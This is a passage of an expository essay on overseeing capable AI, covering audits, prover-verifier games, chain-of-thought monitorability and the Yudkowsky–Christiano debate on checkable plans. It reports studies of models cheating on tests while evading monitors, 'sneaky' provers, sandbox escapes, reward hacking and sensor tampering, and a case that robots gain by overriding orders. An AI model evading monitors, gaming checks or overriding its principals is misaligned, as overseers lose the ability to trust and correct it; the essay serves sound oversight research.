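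In this example an audit beats both options. Once the doctors have built their model, the insurer checks its average prediction against the data. The doctors can't inflate the average, and it can still follow the data, so both losses disappear. But the insurer has to know to check the average.

A regulator that skips the audit and punishes bad results can't tell from the default rate alone whether a wave of defaults came from reckless lending or a recession. If the punishment is severe, even a lender who shares the regulator's aims will turn away good applicants to be safe. Blattner and colleagues assumed an infinite penalty for failing an audit, and they note that milder, graded penalties would make results more useful. So their model supports letting people use systems that the overseer can't fully understand, but not judging those systems by results alone.

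In a 2023 revision, Blattner and colleagues made the condition more exact. Let f be the prediction the lender would ideally make and f* the one the regulator would want. Fit a few readable variables to a function as closely as possible, and let E be the squared error that remains. When the two sides disagree about the prediction itself, a complex model with an audit is better for the regulator if and only if

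E(f − f*) < E(f*)

Forcing a model to be simple can help only if the disagreement between the two sides is easier to summarise than the right answer. If both sides want the same prediction but care about different groups of people, a fully flexible model is best for both, and forcing it to be simple can only do harm.

The researchers tested this on about 300,000 credit files from people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model used 518 variables and the simple one used five. The lender wanted the best forecast of default within two years, and the regulator also wanted similar scores for minority and majority applicants. None of the models used ethnicity as an input. The table gives results on files kept out of training, assuming the lender approves everyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying.

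| Model | Majority's lead in approval rate (percentage points) | Mean squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, general audit | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted audit | about 0 | 0.1031 |

The general audit covered the five variables that best predicted repayment, while the targeted audit covered the five that best predicted whether an applicant belonged to a minority. The targeted audit removed the gap and raised the prediction error by about 10%. The regulator's simple model raised the error by 22% and still left a gap.

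The researchers repeated the exercise with a regulator who worried about recessions. They assumed that 50,000 people whose card applications had recently failed would all repay in a good economy and all default in a bad one. The complex model with a targeted audit again predicted better than the regulator's simple model, with errors of 0.156 against 0.175 in the bad economy and 0.125 against 0.133 in the good one.

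These gains are large for such light oversight, but the regulator knew exactly what the disagreement was about. In the model, the agent complies with everything the audit covers and does as it likes with the rest. People who want to keep an AI within what its overseers understand worry about harms that nobody would think to look for, and a regulator can't choose five variables to detect those. The general audit is somewhat reassuring because it removed most of the gap without targeting it. But this worked because the variables that predict repayment also carry information about group membership, and an unknown fault might not overlap with the audit in this way.

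### When obeying a person makes things worse

Overseers also give orders, and their orders contain mistakes. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, asked how much a robot loses if it always does what it is told. In their model, a human knows what she wants but sometimes orders the wrong thing. The robot doesn't know what she wants and has to learn it from her orders. The probability that she orders an action is proportional to

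exp(value of the action / β)

where a larger β means that she makes more mistakes.

Suppose she values coffee at 2 and tea at 0, and β is 2. She orders coffee 73% of the time and tea, by mistake, 27% of the time. A robot that always obeys earns 1.46 on average. A robot that has watched her long enough to learn that she prefers coffee brings it whatever she orders, and earns 2. Milli and colleagues call the difference, here 0.54, the *autonomy advantage*.

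"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that a robot that models the human correctly and updates its beliefs properly never does worse on average than an obedient one. It behaves exactly like the obedient one only if the human never makes mistakes. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot eventually gains by using its own judgement, although it also takes longer to learn what she wants.

The advantage can reverse if the robot's model leaves out something she cares about. Suppose coffee keeps her awake, so in the evening it is worth −2 to her, while tea is still worth 0. The robot's model doesn't include the time of day. If fewer than half of her orders come in the evening, she still orders coffee most often, so the robot treats every order for tea as a slip and brings coffee. In the evening it earns −2, while an obedient robot would earn −0.54 on average. If more than about 27% of her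 orders come in the evening, she would be better off with the obedient robot.

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. Robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often and still did better than those that always obeyed. They also found that a robot that estimates preferences by *maximum likelihood*, choosing the preferences that make the human's past orders most probable, should nearly always follow the first order it receives. If it refuses, its model is probably missing something. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

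An overseer who sees a robot refuse an order for tea can't tell whether it noticed a mistake in the order or overlooked the time of day. The results could show which, but only if someone measured how well the person who ordered the tea slept.

### A result most experts did not expect

In mathematics, people can sometimes check a result completely. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the usual way takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 researchers had brought the power down to about 2.371. The lowest power that any method can approach is the *exponent of matrix multiplication*. It can't be less than 2, because the product has n² entries. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, recounts that many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY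 SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes that he often heard colleagues express "extreme confidence" in that value, though he doubted it himself.

The exponent is 9/4. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that some method achieves this exponent, and on 24 November it published a 111-page proof that no method can achieve a lower one. For matrices with n = 10,000 rows, n^(9/4) is ten times n².

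A reviewer who approved only sensible-looking research would probably have rejected the November project. Its goal was to prove something many experts thought was false, and Aaronson had never expected proving any bound above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, perhaps the most famous open problem in computer science. The argument is also unintuitive. It assumes that a faster method exists, then uses that method to shrink a certain kind of network repeatedly until it is smaller than a separate theorem allows.

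People can accept this result without finding it plausible, because OpenAI also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that a proof checker can read. They do still need to read the statement that the proof establishes, which Maier found short and readable. It lists the permitted operations, requires the output to equal the matrix product exactly, and defines the exponent. In early December, *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reported that an independent rebuild of the Lean proof passed two separate checking programs.

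People came to understand the October result afterwards. Several researchers proved it again in their own ways, and before the end of the month Shpilka (2026) had explained it for other people in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Checking matters because long AI-generated arguments can be wrong. That same month, OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts, none of which it had written in Lean, after someone found a sign error.

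Even here, people have to make sure the program checked the statement they care about. The Lean version covers methods that add, subtract and multiply, while the written proof also covers division. The gap is small, because Strassen showed in 1973 that division makes no difference to the exponent over infinite number systems. But London found the same kind of gap in the pneumonia project, where people tested a different question from the one they wanted to answer.

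Most decisions have no exact definition of success that a program can check. Nobody can define good care for a patient as exactly as Lean defines a matrix product, and training on an approximate definition invites reward hacking. A record of good decisions also covers only situations that have already come up, whereas a proof about matrix products covers every matrix. If a hospital sends a patient home and she dies, the record can't show whether she would have survived on the ward. Testing a bad treatment can also harm the patients in the trial, whereas checking a false proof harms no one.

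### Accurate systems, worse decisions

When a person uses an AI system's output to make the final decision, the system's accuracy does not determine how good the decision will be. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues that people who care only about results should therefore often want explanations too. Buijsman is arguing against London, among others, and uses London's own standard to do so.

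One study asked people to spot deceptive hotel reviews and gave some of them advice from an AI system that was right 86% of the time. People without advice got 55.5% right and people with it got 53.9%, because they kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where the system disagreed. People can also do worse by trusting an AI too much. In an experiment with 181 recruiters, those whose AI assistant was 85% accurate judged candidates less accurately than those whose assistant was only 75% accurate, and spent less time on the task.

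There is little evidence, as Buijsman admits, that seeing why a system gave its answer helps people judge when to follow it. Common explanation tools, such as scores for how much each input mattered, hardly improve people's decisions. Buijsman blames the tools, since people who use them are no better at predicting the system's behaviour. In a few studies, explanations that made the particular task easier to check did reduce over-reliance. In another study, people solved puzzles with a chatbot. Those who got answers without explanations relied on it more than those who got both, and kept relying on it after its answers got worse.

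Explanations may also improve results over time. An applicant who knows what data a lender used can correct a wrong address or a missing payment. But if the data are right and the reasoning is bad, the applicant needs to know the reasoning to argue against it. Developers also find it harder to fix a mistake when they don't know its cause. Buijsman is less sure of this, because even developers who know the cause often have few ways to fix the mistake beyond retraining the system.

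In the hotel study, the AI would have got 86% right if it had decided by itself, about 32 percentage points more than the people it was advising. Someone who follows London could say that the human was the problem and should be left out, a conclusion the study supports at least as well. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still gives better results despite all these difficulties, an argument from results can't count against it. Arguments of another kind remain, for instance that people should be able to understand and challenge decisions about their own lives even when this doesn't improve the outcome. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously in medicine, but not against every medical AI that lacks explanations.

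Buijsman proposes keeping opaque systems away from the final decision. One system for suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests which tests to run next and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor, who can justify it from the test results. At one health insurer, an AI system pays the claims it scores highly and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. The system cannot refuse a claim, so the worst it can do alone is pay one that the company should have rejected, and any customer whose claim is rejected can ask a person for the reasons. This works because the employees can assess difficult claims themselves. If an AI proposed a treatment or policy that no person could assess, there would be no one to pass it to.

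## The case for making the AI's work easier to check

When nobody can assess an AI's proposal, people can still ask for it in a form they can check. On this view, the AI may search by any method and reach answers no person would have thought of, as long as a weaker judge can check them. This relies on answers being easier to check than to find. For example, finding which two large primes someone multiplied together can take years, but checking a proposed pair by multiplying them takes a moment.

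Lean proofs meet this demand almost completely. Most work has no equivalent of Lean, so researchers have tried to train language models to write solutions that weaker models and people can judge. Others have tried to improve the judge, for instance by teaching grandmasters chess concepts from a stronger program. The argument for training models to write easily judged solutions depends on whether the training reduces accuracy or requires more computation, and by how much.

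### A game between a prover and a verifier

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI first trained a large model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics using outcome supervision, without rewarding legibility. The model became much more accurate, but it also began solving each problem in several ways. Its solutions grew longer, and late in training they were mostly unintelligible even when the answer was right.

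The proposed remedy is a game between two models. The large model, the *prover*, writes solutions. The *verifier*, which took about a thousandth as much computation to pretrain, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. An instruction puts the prover in one of two roles. In both, it earns reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but the solutions must be correct in the *helpful* role and wrong in the *sneaky* role.

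In each round, the researchers first train the verifier on a mixture of correct and wrong solutions, labeled using the known answers. Then they hold the verifier fixed and train the prover against it. The prover writes a batch of solutions to each problem, and any solution that the verifier scores below the batch's average gets −1. A solution that scores above the average is rewarded or penalized by the difference, depending on whether it fits the prover's role. For example, a solution 0.6 above the average gets +0.6 if it is correct and the prover is helpful, or if it is wrong and the prover is sneaky. Otherwise it gets −0.6. The round ends once the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The researchers then add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and reset both models to their starting state before the next round.

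Each verifier has trained on the tricks that fooled the last one, so the sneaky prover needs subtler ones. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), gives a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In the first round, the sneaky prover got Shawna's age right but then wrote that five times 9 is 36. In the third, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three and did the rest of the arithmetic correctly.

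Kirchner and colleagues proved that if the verifier commits to its scores first and the provers respond as well as they can, the game has an equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness can both hold. The proof assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions, but no real model can represent every such function. So they also tested soundness by training new sneaky provers against the finished verifiers. After the first round, none of these provers broke a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. Some could still break a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size until the fourth round.

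The game also failed when the two models were too far apart or too close in size. With a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the prover wrote nonsense. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a tiny verifier cannot check the work at all, and that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. They admit that poor tuning might explain both failures. If there is a lower limit on the verifier's relative size, it is a problem for human overseers, whose abilities do not grow with the models. Developers could enlarge the verifier along with the prover, but the solutions might then suit a reader much more capable than a person.

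### The price in accuracy

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions written for a small verifier also suit people by giving 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. They collected about 16,000 judgements. They also charted the model's accuracy at each stage, and *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the two final figures as roughly 80% and 60%. The starting figure in the table follows from OpenAI's statement that checkability training achieved half the improvement of training for correctness alone.

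| Stage | Model's accuracy | Errors by human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Start, after light training on human-written mathematics | About 40% (inferred) | Few |
| After training for correct answers only | About 80% | Nearly twice as many as at the start |
| After checkability training | About 60% | About as many as at the start |

The *legibility tax* is the accuracy lost when a model is trained to give solutions that are easy to check as well as correct. Here it is about 20 percentage points. On 1,000 problems, the legible model gets 400 wrong, compared with 200 for the model trained only for correctness.

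Easier checking doesn't obviously make up for that. Suppose people misjudge 10% of the legible solutions and 20% of the illegible ones, whether the solutions are right or wrong. They accept 540 of the legible model's 600 correct solutions and 40 of its 400 wrong ones. They accept 640 of the illegible model's 800 correct solutions and 40 of its 200 wrong ones. The illegible model therefore gives them 100 more right answers with the same number of mistakes. If they always misjudge illegible solutions twice as often, the illegible model stays ahead until they misjudge 20% of the legible ones. This comparison probably overstates the illegible model's advantage, because the judges' accuracy fell most on problems that model could not reliably solve, and most of its wrong answers would come from those.

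The calculation also covers only honest mistakes. People need legibility most when training has pushed a model towards wrong answers that look right, but the human evidence on this is thin. Only ten people judged the sneaky prover's solutions, and the pilot showed them the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. They judged the solutions fairly accurately, but less accurately in later rounds. Training seems to have made the sneaky prover better at fooling people, even though it also made the verifier more robust.

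Checkability training also needs problems with known answers, so developers can use it only where someone can already grade the result. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that models trained this way on many subjects would also write legibly about questions nobody can grade, but they used a single set of school problems and did not test this.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues thought they might have overestimated how much accuracy is lost by making solutions legible, because their model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it to the reader. They suggested letting one model work in any form and training another to turn that working into a legible solution.

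Kim and Lee, of KAIST, tried this. They trained a *solver* only to get correct answers, froze it, and then trained a *translator* to rewrite its solutions so that a smaller verifier could check them. A sneaky translator is given the right answer and learns to write convincing arguments for wrong ones. The rounds otherwise work much as before.

The solver and translators were versions of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, and the verifier had 1.5 billion. Kim and Lee trained them on 16,000 school mathematics problems and tested them on 1,024 others. The untrained model got 9.6% right, the trained solver 57.0%, and the translator 56.9%. Their own version of the ordinary prover-verifier game reached 22.3%. The legibility tax was therefore 34.7 percentage points in the ordinary game and 0.1 points, or about one test problem, with a translator.

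The larger figure is probably too high because Kim and Lee's ordinary prover had to write its checkable solution without reasoning first, which they acknowledge may have reduced its accuracy. The smaller figure is more reliable, but it is less impressive than it looks because the translator is given the solver's final answer and instructed to end with it.

The reward does little to keep the translation faithful to the solution. Training penalises the translator if its final answer differs from the solver's, and on the test problems the two matched 99.8% of the time. The translator is also instructed to keep the same reasoning, but the reward doesn't depend on the steps. In one of Kim and Lee's examples, a library lent 42 books on the first day and three times as many on the second, and the task is to find the total. The solver wrote 3 × 42 = 126 and 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training,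 the faithful translator wrote out only the multiplication and then gave 168 as the answer. The sneaky translator wrote out the same multiplication and gave 126, so a reader has to do the missing addition to tell which answer is right.

For a mathematics problem, it may not matter that a translation departs from the solver's reasoning, because a valid argument for the right answer is valid however the solver found it. It matters much more when people want to know why a system made a decision. In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the ordinary agent based its decisions on nationality but left it out of its visible reasoning. A translator for such a system could write a clear justification based on cash flow, keep the decision unchanged, and count as perfectly faithful by this measure.

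Translating a wrong solution is also risky. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and Kim and Lee note in their proof that the faithful translator then has the same task as the sneaky one, making a wrong answer convincing. The reward they used in practice partly counters this. When the solver is wrong, a translation that scores above the batch's average loses more reward the higher it scores. But one that scores below average loses even more, so training does not push the translator to make bad solutions look bad. Kim and Lee showed that separating solving from translating can remove the tax, but they ran no tests with people, so they did not show that the translations are easier for a person to judge.

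### Measuring whether reasoning is readable

People have to look at a system's working to find out how it reached its decision. Many language models now write a *chain of thought*, a stretch of reasoning text, before they answer. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the monitor reading this text is usually another AI model. A model is *monitorable* to the extent that a monitor can predict something of interest about its behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a task.

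A common score for a monitor multiplies the share of bad cases it catches by the share of good cases it clears. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) and others call this g-mean². A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest work.

Researchers can also grade a model's written reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rate reasoning for legibility and for *coverage*, meaning whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to produce the same output. Several leading models of the time scored highly. Emmons and colleagues warn that these ratings describe a model's ordinary behaviour and cannot replace tests of models that deliberately evade a monitor.

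The reasoning can leave out anything that a monitor does not need or can fill in itself. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that skips writing 2 × 2 = 4 in the middle of a long multiplication. A monitor that can supply that fact can still follow the reasoning.

### The price in computation

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reports a way to get more readable reasoning without retraining a model to write differently. It describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments. The researchers trained a family of models whose pretraining computation varied about a hundredfold, gave them all the same kind of reinforcement learning, and ran each one at several levels of reasoning effort. Then they compared models that did equally well on tests of science, competition mathematics and programming.

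A small model that reasoned at length could match a large one that reasoned briefly, and the small one was easier to monitor. The likely reason is that a larger model does more computation per word, so it can do more of its thinking without writing it down. The extra computation needed to get the same capability from the more monitorable model is called the *monitorability tax*. OpenAI charts this trade-off but doesn't give a single figure for it. If, for example, the small model needs a fifth as much computation per word but writes 15 times as many words, it uses three times as much computation overall.

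The comparison has several weaknesses. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so a smaller model might fall further behind on unfamiliar work. The comparison also ignored the time people would spend waiting for longer reasoning. The smaller model could be slightly less capable, which OpenAI also counts as part of the tax.

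Overseers can also use computation to improve readability by asking the model follow-up questions. After a model had answered, the researchers asked it, for example, whether it had used a hint in a meaningful way. The monitor improved more when it could read the model's reasoning about the follow-up question than when it saw only the reply. Overseers can limit these questions to decisions they find suspicious, which avoids the extra computation on the rest.

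Developers often train models to reason more briefly because shorter reasoning costs less to run, but this can make the reasoning harder to check. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) measured how much readability is lost this way and how much further training can restore. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to give shorter reasoning. On a set of hard science questions, its combined score for legibility and coverage fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Further training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the savings in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the savings. Accuracy stayed level or improved on the two other sets of questions where they report it, so the main tradeoff for better readability was longer reasoning.

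The method samples several pieces of reasoning for each question, each followed by an output. It rewards a piece of reasoning for making its own output much more likely than the other pieces would. Vague reasoning that could have led to any of the outputs gets no reward. A separate penalty discourages the model from changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning, and so from inventing a private code.

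Anwar and colleagues also applied the method to a small model they had trained to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor. At first, the model cheated on 86% of problems, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. Afterwards, the model cheated on 27% of problems, and the monitor caught 37% of the cheating. The share of all solutions that involved undetected cheating therefore fell from about 85% to about 17%, although the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating.

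Guan and colleagues say OpenAI tries to avoid training that puts strong pressure directly on a model's reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues warned in 2024 that any such pressure might teach models to hide their intentions. Anwar and colleagues reply that their reward never uses a monitor's verdict, so training does not show the model which monitor to evade. They admit that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning.

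### Why computation may be easier to give up

The prover-verifier game reduces accuracy. The model gets some questions wrong that it could have got right, and people don't know which ones. A translator, a smaller model that reasons for longer, and follow-up questions mostly require more computation instead. An operator can estimate in advance how much computation these will take and use them only for important decisions.

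The value of a review, cH − fG, shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose more readable reasoning raises c, the share of harm the reviewer stops, by 0.1 without changing how many good decisions the reviewer rejects. If the possible harm H is 129 units, as in the earlier example with one large harm, the extra computation is worth buying for less than 12.9 units. If H is 30, the limit is 3. A legibility tax would also leave fewer good decisions to approve.

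Longer reasoning takes more computation and slows answers, so a company that uses it may lose customers to one that does not. Some tasks are also beyond a smaller model, however long it reasons. If only the newest and largest model can do a task, the company must again choose between capability and readability.

### Newer models write down less of what they do

Measurements from 2026 suggest that this choice is becoming more common. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) and colleagues at OpenAI found that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its reasoning contains. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

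Astra, one of OpenAI's most capable models, already scores lower than earlier models on OpenAI's standard monitorability evaluations, according to its system card (quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in AISI's tests, many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

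One of these tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any steps. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model's problems. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

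An apparent decline in monitorability can be a measurement error. In OpenAI's 2025 study, reasoning about *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, seemed to become less monitorable late in one training run. Guan and colleagues later found that the model had almost stopped sandbagging, and that the scoring method counted chance mistakes as sandbagging and penalised the monitor for missing them. They now use some samples to check whether the behaviour is present and the rest to score the monitor. This correction does not affect the test of unwritten mathematics, which involves no monitor.

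When a model's reasoning becomes less informative, people have to rely more on watching what it does, and OpenAI found in 2025 that monitoring actions and outputs alone was far less effective than monitoring reasoning as well. AISI tested such an action monitor by telling models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a model can reach. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 凤凰网 reports, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

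## The case that the restriction costs too much and protects too little

Critics object that letting an AI system take only the steps its overseers can judge for themselves would make it so much weaker that developers wouldn't use it. The restriction may seem safer as AI reasoning becomes harder to read, but critics argue that it wouldn't stop the worst plans, because an overseer can approve a harmful plan without seeing the harm.

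### What supervisors would give up

In 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a four-year project to find out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In an online discussion of the plan, Christiano described a "basic tension". If overseers evaluate proposed actions, the AI easily becomes uncompetitive, because it can't use knowledge the overseers lack about the consequences. If they evaluate outcomes, the AI may take over the sensors or the reward channel, because that earns the highest reward.

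Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) quoted this and agreed in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*. An alignment tax is whatever developers give up to make a system safer, and Mowshowitz called it "huge" if the supervisor has to understand everything the AI does. But he didn't conclude that people should reject it. He wrote that organisations already accept this tax with human employees and plausibly lose most of the potential productivity of many of their most capable people, but often decide that the alternative is worse.

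In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discusses a training method that rewards an AI only for how good its next step would look in an audit, whether or not the project succeeds. He commented that he had never heard of a manager who supervised anyone this way. He explains that an employee can make every step of a project clear to her boss, which is annoying but feasible, and that even a lazy employee knows she will see her boss next week. He compares the AI to an employee who believes, each time she writes an email, that the world will end when she presses Send and that her boss will then judge her on that email alone.

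Mowshowitz's tax applies to any rule that requires a supervisor to understand a decision, including a simple veto. The extra burden Byrnes describes comes from the training method. Suppose an AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature the factory tempers its steel at. This may be the right question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the project can't tell. Nothing else in the training favours steps that advance the project, so the auditor has to pick out the one useful proposal from perhaps a million similar-looking ones. To do that reliably, the auditor might have to redo much of the project.

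Byrnes sees the same difficulty when an AI needs information. Suppose it proposes buying a $225 laser safety standard because it is unsure of a rule. The auditor can judge whether a person would be unsure, but can't see whether the AI is. Training then favours purchases that look informative to the auditor, which may not be the ones that help the AI.

Byrnes concluded that the tax on very capable systems might be effectively infinite, meaning they couldn't do anything significant. He thought it might be zero or even negative for the systems of 2023. He also warned that his argument assumed future AI would learn mainly by reinforcement, somewhat as a brain does, and might not apply to language models. The MONA coding experiment gives some reason to think the tax is lower for language models, because the agent kept writing decent tests although training didn't reward it. But the task was short,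 and a habit that training doesn't reward could fade.

Christiano likewise thought that judging steps was about as competitive as judging results in most domains in 2023, but that the gap could grow quickly. He added that a large gap would be a warning in itself, because it would indicate that the model understood things about the world that its overseers didn't.

### Why a safer system might go unused

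If one company restricts its AI this way and another doesn't, customers will probably prefer the second company's AI. Mowshowitz points out that self-interest won't correct this, because a developer gets the benefits of being first but bears only a small fraction of the harm if its system causes a catastrophe.

Suppose five developers could each reduce the expected damage to the world by 100 units by restricting their AI. Each developer bears 2% of any damage, so restricting its own system saves it 2 units. A developer that restricts alone would lose 10 units of profit to its rivals, so none does. If all five restrict, each loses only 1 unit of profit, because customers have no unrestricted system to switch to, and the lower total damage saves each of them 10 units, for a net gain of 9. But a developer that then secretly drops the restriction could take 10 units of profit from the others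 while adding only 2 to its own expected losses.

A voluntary agreement would therefore be fragile. Regulators could enforce it by inspecting how developers train their systems, or they could make developers pay for more of the damage. If a developer had to pay for 15% of the damage, restricting its system would save it 15 units, so it would be worthwhile even if no other developer did the same. However, no court can collect more than a company's assets, and the catastrophes these writers worry about would do much more damage than that.

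In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky predicts that two years after the leading AI developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. He thinks that if the most powerful developers all held back, they would delay this but not prevent it, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped everywhere. A sponge is perfectly safe, he writes, but building one doesn't stop a competitor from building a deadly AI six months later. So he thinks a safe AI has to do something *pivotal*, meaning powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one.

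In his response, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agrees that coordination would be difficult and that countries have often failed at it when the stakes were clearer. But he thinks safe systems could reduce the danger without any single decisive act. Even if they were somewhat weaker than their rivals, they could advance safety research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and use up opportunities that a dangerous system would need to grow.

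How much weaker a restricted AI could be and still be acceptable to developers depends on how seriously they take the risk. In a debate with a more pessimistic researcher, Christiano predicted that 5 to 50% of total investment would go to alignment, while the other researcher expected only 1 to 5%. Christiano also expected concern about the risk to delay AI by three to six months if the danger looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in his typical bad scenario. If he is right, developers might accept a restriction that shortens their lead by a few months, but even then they would not accept the infinite tax that Byrnes feared.

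### Whether people can check a plan that matters

Yudkowsky also argues that approval would fail to protect people even if every developer adopted it. "There is no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable," he writes, where AGI means artificial general intelligence. People need an AI for such a task only because it knows something they don't, at the very least that a certain series of actions will work. Without that knowledge, they can't work out everything else the actions will do. If they can foresee all the effects, the AI must be much weaker than people in that field. Someone in the thirteenth century, for example, could have studied an air conditioner's design without understanding why it blew cold air, because it relies on physics that nobody knew then.

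Yudkowsky's claim is only about outputs powerful enough to stop every rival, so ordinary checkable work doesn't refute it. OpenAI's proof about matrix multiplication shows that people can reliably check a result they couldn't have found. But a proof has no effect on the world until somebody uses it, and he thinks people can't check effects on the world.

Christiano called the claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He wrote that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". When readers asked for examples, he said that a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with it, and that people can test a chip they couldn't have built. When others asked about a designer who is trying to deceive, he answered that it is apparently much harder to make a useless chip look useful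 than to make a useful one, and that recognising a good argument against the fake is easier than designing it.

Critics think he is generalising from cases where checking happens to be easy. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that the intuition that checking is easier comes from problems in NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* traces its author's disagreement with Christiano about AI largely to this point, since someone who thinks checking is easy has much less reason to worry about delegating safety research to AI. Even without deception, checkers can miss an error for years, as when mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years.

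Mowshowitz makes a similar point about peer review. Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, had cited evidence that reviewers agree 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. When two reviewers disagree, one of them must be wrong if there is a right answer, so at least 11.5% of their verdicts are wrong. Mowshowitz adds that if 99% of tasks are easy to check, people should expect an AI to deceive them on the other 1%.

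Christiano accepts that people can't check everything. In a footnote, he says that an AI might tamper with sensors in ways people couldn't recognise even after studying its proposed actions for a very long time, and that some bad actions have no recognisable consequences for many years. So he and Yudkowsky agree that people can't check some plans, but disagree about whether people would need to rely on such plans.

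Suppose a hospital has two backup generators, and each fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail in one power cut in 10,000. An AI proposes fitting the first generator with a new controller that halves its failure rate, and later proposes the same for the second. Each step looks sound and does make that generator more reliable. But if half of the remaining failures come from a software fault that stops every controller of this model at once, both generators now fail in about one power cut in 400, 25 times as often as before.

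Christiano's view fits this case well. An engineer who couldn't have designed the controller can still ask whether the two generators share any parts, and a second AI searching for objections could ask this too. But someone has to consider the generators together, and an overseer who approves one step at a time may never do that. If the connection depended on physics that no engineer knew, as in Yudkowsky's air conditioner, nobody would know what to ask.

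MONA doesn't help if the AI makes this proposal by mistake, because the overseer approves both steps. But if the AI earns reward for low recorded energy costs, and a total blackout erases the records, ordinary reinforcement learning could strengthen both steps because together they lead to a high reward. MONA would not, because the overseer didn't foresee the blackout and training passes no credit back from it.

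*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in the evidence that an AI is safe. In its scenario, AI agents do most of the research that developers use to decide whether to release the next model. The agents aren't trying to sabotage anything, but the overall assessment could still be catastrophically wrong "even if no individual piece of evidence is wrong".

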